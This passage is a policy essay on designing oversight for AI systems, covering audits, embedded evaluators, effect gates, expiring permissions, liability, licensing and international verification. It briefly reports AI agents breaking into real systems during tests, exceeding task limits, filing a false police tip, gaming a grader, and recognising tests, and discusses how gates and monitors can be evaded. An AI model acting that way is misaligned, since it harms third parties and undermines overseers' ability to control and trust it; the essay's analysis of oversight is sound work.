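A controlled experiment like Vaid's can show that a mechanism exists, because the experimenter changes one thing and measures the effect. An incident shows that a failure can happen on real systems outside an experiment. Neither shows how often such failures happen across all use, and the available counts vary enormously depending on what people counted.

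Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found break-ins at three organisations by reviewing old transcripts. The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so the rate was about 1 in 47,000. AISI found that models went beyond the limits of their task in 10 of the 122 runs it analysed after its own incident, or about 1 in 12. This nearly 4,000-fold difference doesn't mean that AISI's models were more dangerous, because AISI counted a broader kind of misconduct, had deliberately given its agents internet access and had set up some of the tasks incorrectly. Anthropic's models could break in only when a configuration error connected them to the internet.

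The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic first reviewed cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later extended the review to tests on live websites, reinforcement learning and its own use of Claude, and found the false police tip and other incidents. Because the increase reflects a wider search, it doesn't show whether such behaviour has become more common.

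## What the results imply for the design of AI oversight

Nobody knows how often AI systems do serious harm in use, so regulators have to choose their methods without a known failure rate. The formal results and field studies support six designs. Each requires the regulator to observe something, but not the full state of an AI system.

| Design | Result behind it | What the regulator must still observe | How it fails |
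|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection by auditors the company neither chooses nor pays | The Gujarat trial | Conduct on an ordinary day | Inspectors are too few, or the company rewards them in other ways |
| Inside access and mandatory logs | Systems that give the same outputs can differ inside | The fact the rule is about, such as where a message's contents came from | Logs omit that fact, or nobody reads them |
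| A gate on effects | A monitor can enforce a rule if it can block every violation | Every request to act on the outside world | A harmful request looks ordinary, or there is a way around the gate |
| Design rules that make hidden faults fade | Detectability | Whether the system follows the design | Faults persist in parts the rule doesn't cover |
| Liability for outcomes | Becker's condition | The harm and who caused it | The company can't pay, or nobody can trace the harm |
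| Licensing with the burden of proof on the developer | A regulator can refuse whatever nobody has shown to be safe | Evidence that an unsafe system can't easily imitate | Systems recognise tests, or developers retry until they pass |

### Auditors and inspectors

The main federal commitment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with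 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before they have minimum standards to audit against.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company will hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. A new California law creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Validation may keep out incompetent auditors, but the Gujarat trial improved reports by changing auditors' incentives, not their qualifications.

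A government could copy the Gujarat trial more closely. It could assign auditors by lottery, pay them from a levy on AI companies and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. A test is easier to repeat on a saved copy of an AI model than on a factory chimney. But few organisations can test the most advanced models. An auditor that also sold other services to AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as the firms that ran China's air monitors, so the government would have to ban such contracts too.

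Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as those built by the company that made the underlying model.

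Capacity may be a greater problem than legal power. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent requests about training data alone to more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one person per company.

A company that ignores or misleads the AI Office risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, 3% is €900 million. If the AI Office detects one deception in ten, the expected fine is at most €90 million, which deters only deceptions worth less than that. The company takes in €2.5 billion a month, so releasing a model a few weeks early could be worth more than the expected fine.

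Other people can supply signals that the company doesn't control. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and businesses that build products on other companies' models. Employees see what happens between inspections, and a company can't schedule its conduct to avoid them, as a county can when it knows the monitoring calendar, but they may stay silent if they fear losing their jobs.

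### Evaluators inside the laboratory

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would go further than either regime. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work within each company with "employee-like access". Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

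The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted the evaluators to report incidents, examine training processes and check whether companies follow the safety practices they claim to follow, in addition to testing finished models. The study of o3 and its grader needed that access to training, because outsiders can't retrain successive versions of a model.

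Access to a company's records helps oversight only if someone examines them. Anthropic had the transcript of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days before it discovered the tip. An evaluator reading 100 transcripts a day would need about six working years to get through the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed after its break-ins. Evaluators therefore need software to search the records, and they need to run it themselves, because a company that ran the search could control what it found.

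Evaluators may also get less access than they were promised. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. According to thezvi, a company could also easily game the required risk reports, and Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as the real one. A law could reduce this problem by letting evaluators choose which records to examine and requiring the company to log every request it refuses.

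Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to determine reliably whether a given model will become dangerous, so approval would certify companies as safe without making them safer. This is a serious objection to relying on a licence, but a weaker one to embedded evaluators, who can check whether a company secured its systems or monitored a training run even if they cannot predict what a model will do.

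The plan is also far from becoming law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

### A gate that allows for unseen risk

A gate that judges each request separately can miss harm spread over many requests. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of an AI agent that transfers $4,800 five times to the same account. Each transfer is normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below the amount that banks have to report. Marín and Chaudhary propose that a gate should allow an action x only if

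S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε.

S(x) is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, based on the available evidence. B(x) is an estimated upper bound on risk the gate can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. The three parts of B(x) cover changes in the agent's behaviour over time, unequal treatment of different groups, and patterns that appear only across a sequence of actions.

Suppose the agent's capacity is 0.8 and the margin is 0.1. Before the first transfer, the three risks are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the gate requires a capacity of at least 0.5 and allows the transfer. By the fifth transfer, the sequence looks suspicious and its risk has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. The gate now requires 0.9 and blocks the transfer.

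The software that adjusts the gate can tighten the agent's limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen the limits. Otherwise an attacker could behave well until the limits relaxed. Marín and Chaudhary prove that this software always has a permitted move, since it may always stop the agent. The proof doesn't show that the agent will remain useful. People would have to decide when to loosen the limits, and the restricted agent might produce little evidence to guide them, as with Warren and Wilkening's factory.

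Marín and Chaudhary call their rule a design principle, not a theorem, and leave measuring how well it works to later research. The bound is the difficult part because, by the two-world argument, a bound high enough to stop an agent that hides its aims will also stop a harmless agent that gives the same signals. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that some kinds of deception may need another term in B(x), but adding a term doesn't provide a signal for estimating it.

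The penalties used to train the system's thresholds also appear to be wrong. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer needless blocks to missed dangers, but they set the penalty at 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss. A system trained with those penalties would learn to tolerate misses to avoid false alarms.

### Rules that limit hidden growth

A regulator can require designs in which hidden faults disappear without anyone finding them. Suppose an AI agent wrongly gains one permission every 100 days on average and nobody notices. After a year, it has on average between three and four permissions it shouldn't have. If every permission expires after seven days, the average number of wrong permissions at any moment is 0.07. The regulator then only has to check that permissions expire, which is much easier than finding each mistake.

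Restarting agents from a clean copy may remove bad habits in the same way, such as the cheating that carried over within a conversation in Vaid's experiments. But a restart can't remove a fault that training put into the model, because every clean copy has it. Deleting an agent's history could also destroy the log that an investigator needs, so the log has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

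Amodei's waiting period would slow a hidden process without making it fade. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares a 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction. Suppose a company needs 300 days to build each new model. A 75-day wait stretches this to 375 days and cuts the pace by 20%. If AI systems shorten the work to 30 days, the same wait stretches it to 105 days and cuts the pace by 71%. The rule therefore restrains fast progress most, even if the regulator can't measure its speed.

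The wait still allows acceleration. At one model every 105 days, the company builds almost three times as many models a year as it did when each took 300 days without a wait. This supports a criticism from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The regulator also has to verify that nobody in the company uses the new model for research during the wait, and to define "new model" so that a company can't avoid the rule by releasing many small updates.

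### When liability is enough

Liability lets a company decide which precautions are worthwhile. How well it works depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one company owns an AI agent that may overcharge customers, and another owns a model that may help cause a national disaster. Each company is worth $1 billion and cares only about its average profit. For now, assume that victims always trace the harm to the company and that courts award full damages, up to everything the company owns.

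| | Overcharging | National disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance without precautions | 10% | 1% |
| Yearly chance with precautions | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly cost of precautions | $2 million | $100 million |
| Average harm the precautions prevent | $4.5 million | $900 million |
| Average damages they save the company | $4.5 million | $9 million |

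The company with the billing agent will take precautions, because they cost $2 million and save it $4.5 million. It will do so even if victims trace only 45% of the harm. Overcharging shows up on bills afterwards, and the company can refund it. A regulator's review of the product before release, at $5 million a year, would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

The other company will not take precautions. They would cost $100 million and prevent $900 million of harm on average, but they would save the company only $9 million because it can never lose more than $1 billion. It would have to be worth about $11 billion for liability to make the precautions worth their cost. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that (Bullock calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company), so the limit on assets matters most for smaller developers. But even a very large company might be worth much less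 after causing a disaster, when it had to pay.

Even a wealthy company can't undo irreversible harm. Damages can't bring back the dead, and a court corrects a company's misjudgement too late if the first case is catastrophic. A regulator therefore has to require the precautions in advance. Suppose it spends $50 million a year on reviews and gets the company to take precautions only one time in ten. The average gain after the cost of the precautions is still $80 million, which is more than the reviews cost. This assumes that the precautions work and that the regulator can tell whether the company has taken them.

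Liability can still supplement prior restriction. thezvi quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with AI legislation. Such liability gives a company a reason to address risks the regulator overlooked, at least for harm up to the value of its assets.

### What a licence has to prove

Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that a model is safe, and missing evidence counts against the developer. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The regulator should refuse a licence if the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. Now suppose the model passes every test, but the evaluators are only 80% sure that it behaves the same way in use, and they estimate a 10% chance of disaster if it doesn't. The overall chance of disaster is then at least 2%, and more tests of the same kind can't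 reduce it.

The developer would need another kind of evidence, such as results from examining the model's internal activity or from tests that vary the cues a model might use to recognise a test. Otherwise, the regulator could license the model only behind a gate that limits what the model can do. If the gate cut the cost of a disaster from $100 billion to $20 billion and left the benefits unchanged, the cutoff would rise to 5% and the model would qualify.

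The regulator also has to decide whom to license. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed aircraft-style approval, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Adding a financial test to the compute threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it leaves those with dangerous models to the liability system, which deters them least. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing the count of operations with a measure of capability.

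### When to check an algorithm

Rules can apply to an algorithm before training, between training and use, or once it is in use. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) argues that the middle stage gives regulators an opportunity they don't have with human decisions. A lender's trained model already determines how it will treat every applicant, while nobody can write down in advance how a loan officer will treat them.

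Suppose 8% of a lender's borrowers default. The lender may have been reckless, or it may have been careful but unlucky because a large employer in the area closed. A penalty based on defaults would be the same in either case. If the regulator instead runs each lender's model on the same set of applications, it can see before any loans are made which models approve risky borrowers. A rule written before training, such as a ban on using certain data, can't account for what the lender's data turn out to contain.

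Gillis and colleagues also distinguish the stage a rule applies to from when the regulator checks compliance. A regulator could require every lender to keep a copy of its trained model and examine the copy only if something goes wrong. This saves the cost of examining models that cause no trouble, and it suits harms that a company can repair, such as overcharging. If the harm would be irreversible, the regulator has to check the model before release.

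Checking a trained model may cost more than counting defaults, because the regulator may need the training data and experts who understand the model. Gillis and colleagues give an example in which the check is still worthwhile. They assume that the regulator knows how the training data relate to the conditions the algorithm will meet in use. That may be reasonable for loans, but it is much less reasonable for an AI agent that can meet almost any situation and may recognise when someone is testing it.

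### Weak rules on the wrong company

Many AI products involve two companies, one that develops a general model and another that adapts it for hospitals, banks or law firms. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a weak safety standard can make products less safe if it applies only to the second company.

Suppose, for example, that each point of safety in the finished product earns each of two companies $1 million, and that a company adding s points pays s²/10, in millions of dollars. The developer moves first. Without regulation, each company adds 5 points, so the product has 10 points and each company makes $7.5 million in profit.

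Now the regulator requires the finished product to have at least 8 points of safety and makes the second company responsible for meeting that minimum. The developer can choose to add none, because the second company will then have to add all 8 before it can sell the product. The developer's profit rises to $8 million, the second company's falls to $1.6 million, and safety falls from 10 points to 8. A minimum below 7.5 would have changed nothing, and one above 10 would have raised safety unless it drove the companies out of the market.

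If the regulator instead requires 7 points from the developer and 14 from the finished product, each company adds 7 and makes $9.1 million. Both gain, because each can now invest without worrying that the other will leave all the work to it. Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur for a broad class of costs. They also find that a standard for the developer alone doesn't backfire. The model treats safety as a single number that the regulator can measure, so it can show which company needs a standard but not what that standard should be.

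The European Union currently has something close to the safer arrangement. An amendment to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that it postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, to 2 August 2028. The duties for developers of general-purpose models were not delayed, so they already apply, while many of the companies that use these models do not yet have to meet theirs. But the developers' duties are largely to document their models and manage risks, which may not provide the firm minimum that the theorem assumes.

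### Whether anyone can verify limits on AI development

All these designs assume a regulator with authority over the company. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that this assumption fails for the worldwide development of advanced AI, because other countries can't verify what a government or company is doing. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can detect. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds, and Koonin says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from the outside as forecasting the weather.

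Koonin also rejects the comparison with bank supervision. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it has to accept its supervisor. An AI laboratory could move abroad or publish its model. Countries would also have strong reasons to break an agreement, since AI brings military power as well as medical and economic benefits.

The objection is weaker against oversight within a country. Koonin recommends that American laboratories keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, and sees merit in supervising laboratories continuously, as banks are supervised. Regulators of large markets also have some leverage over foreign companies. In serious cases, the European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, but this threat matters little to a company that keeps its most powerful model for its own use.

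The best reply to Koonin's wider claim is that training the most advanced models still requires physical equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. The plan relies on limiting the scale of training, which inspectors would verify by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Inspectors who can examine the chips and records inside data centres may find differences that satellite images don't show.

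The numbers support this reply for now. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At a little over a kilowatt each, the chips use as much electricity as a town. Running them is hard to hide and costs far more than an ordinary cloud account. Koonin's example of a model on rented computers applies better to copying or adapting existing models than to training the most advanced ones.

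But as methods improve, developers need less equipment to reach a given capability. If they learned to get the same result with a fiftieth of the operations, 580 chips would be enough, and inspectors could easily miss them. An agreement would have to lower its limits over time, which would affect more and more ordinary computing. Inspection tools also need to improve. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge the United States to speed up development of technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

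Tracking chips doesn't answer Koonin's argument about self-interest either, because a country can refuse to sign or can expel the inspectors. An expulsion would at least be visible, so other countries would know they could no longer rely on the agreement. Koonin favours narrow agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons. These may attract more signatories, but they could be harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector can count chips, but would need access to a model and records of its use to find out whether anyone had used it to design a weapon.
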